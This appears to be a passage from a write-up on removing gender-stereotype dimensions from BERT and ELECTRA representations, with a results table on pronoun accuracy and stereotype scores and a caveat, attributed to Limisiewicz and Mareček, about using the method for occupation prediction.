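| Model | Measure | Original | All stereotype dimensions deleted | Factual gender kept |
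|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | Correct pronouns | 79.9% | 74.7% | 80.1% |
| Larger BERT | Stereotype score | 0.099 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Smaller BERT | Correct pronouns | 73.2% | 63.2% | 65.9% |
| Smaller BERT | Stereotype score | 0.504 | 0.136 | 0.184 |
| ELECTRA | Correct pronouns | 65.2% | 50.6% | 70.0% |
| ELECTRA | Stereotype score | 0.367 | 0.124 | 0.186 |

The gentler filter worked best on the larger BERT, where it almost eliminated stereotypes and left pronoun accuracy about the same. Deleting all the stereotype dimensions did the most harm to ELECTRA's predictions about women, reducing how often it chose the right pronoun from 62% to 28%. The gentler filter raised this to 64%. The smaller BERT lost accuracy with either filter, so stereotypes can't always be separated from the information a model uses to choose the right pronoun.

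Limisiewicz and Mareček warn against using their method to predict occupations from biographies. The filtered model still represents the gender that pronouns indicate, and a classifier trained on unbalanced data would learn to use it. Standard debiasing of word vectors has the same weakness, because it removes gender from the vector for "nurse" but keeps it in the vector for "she". In Prost and colleagues' experiment, it widened the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women.
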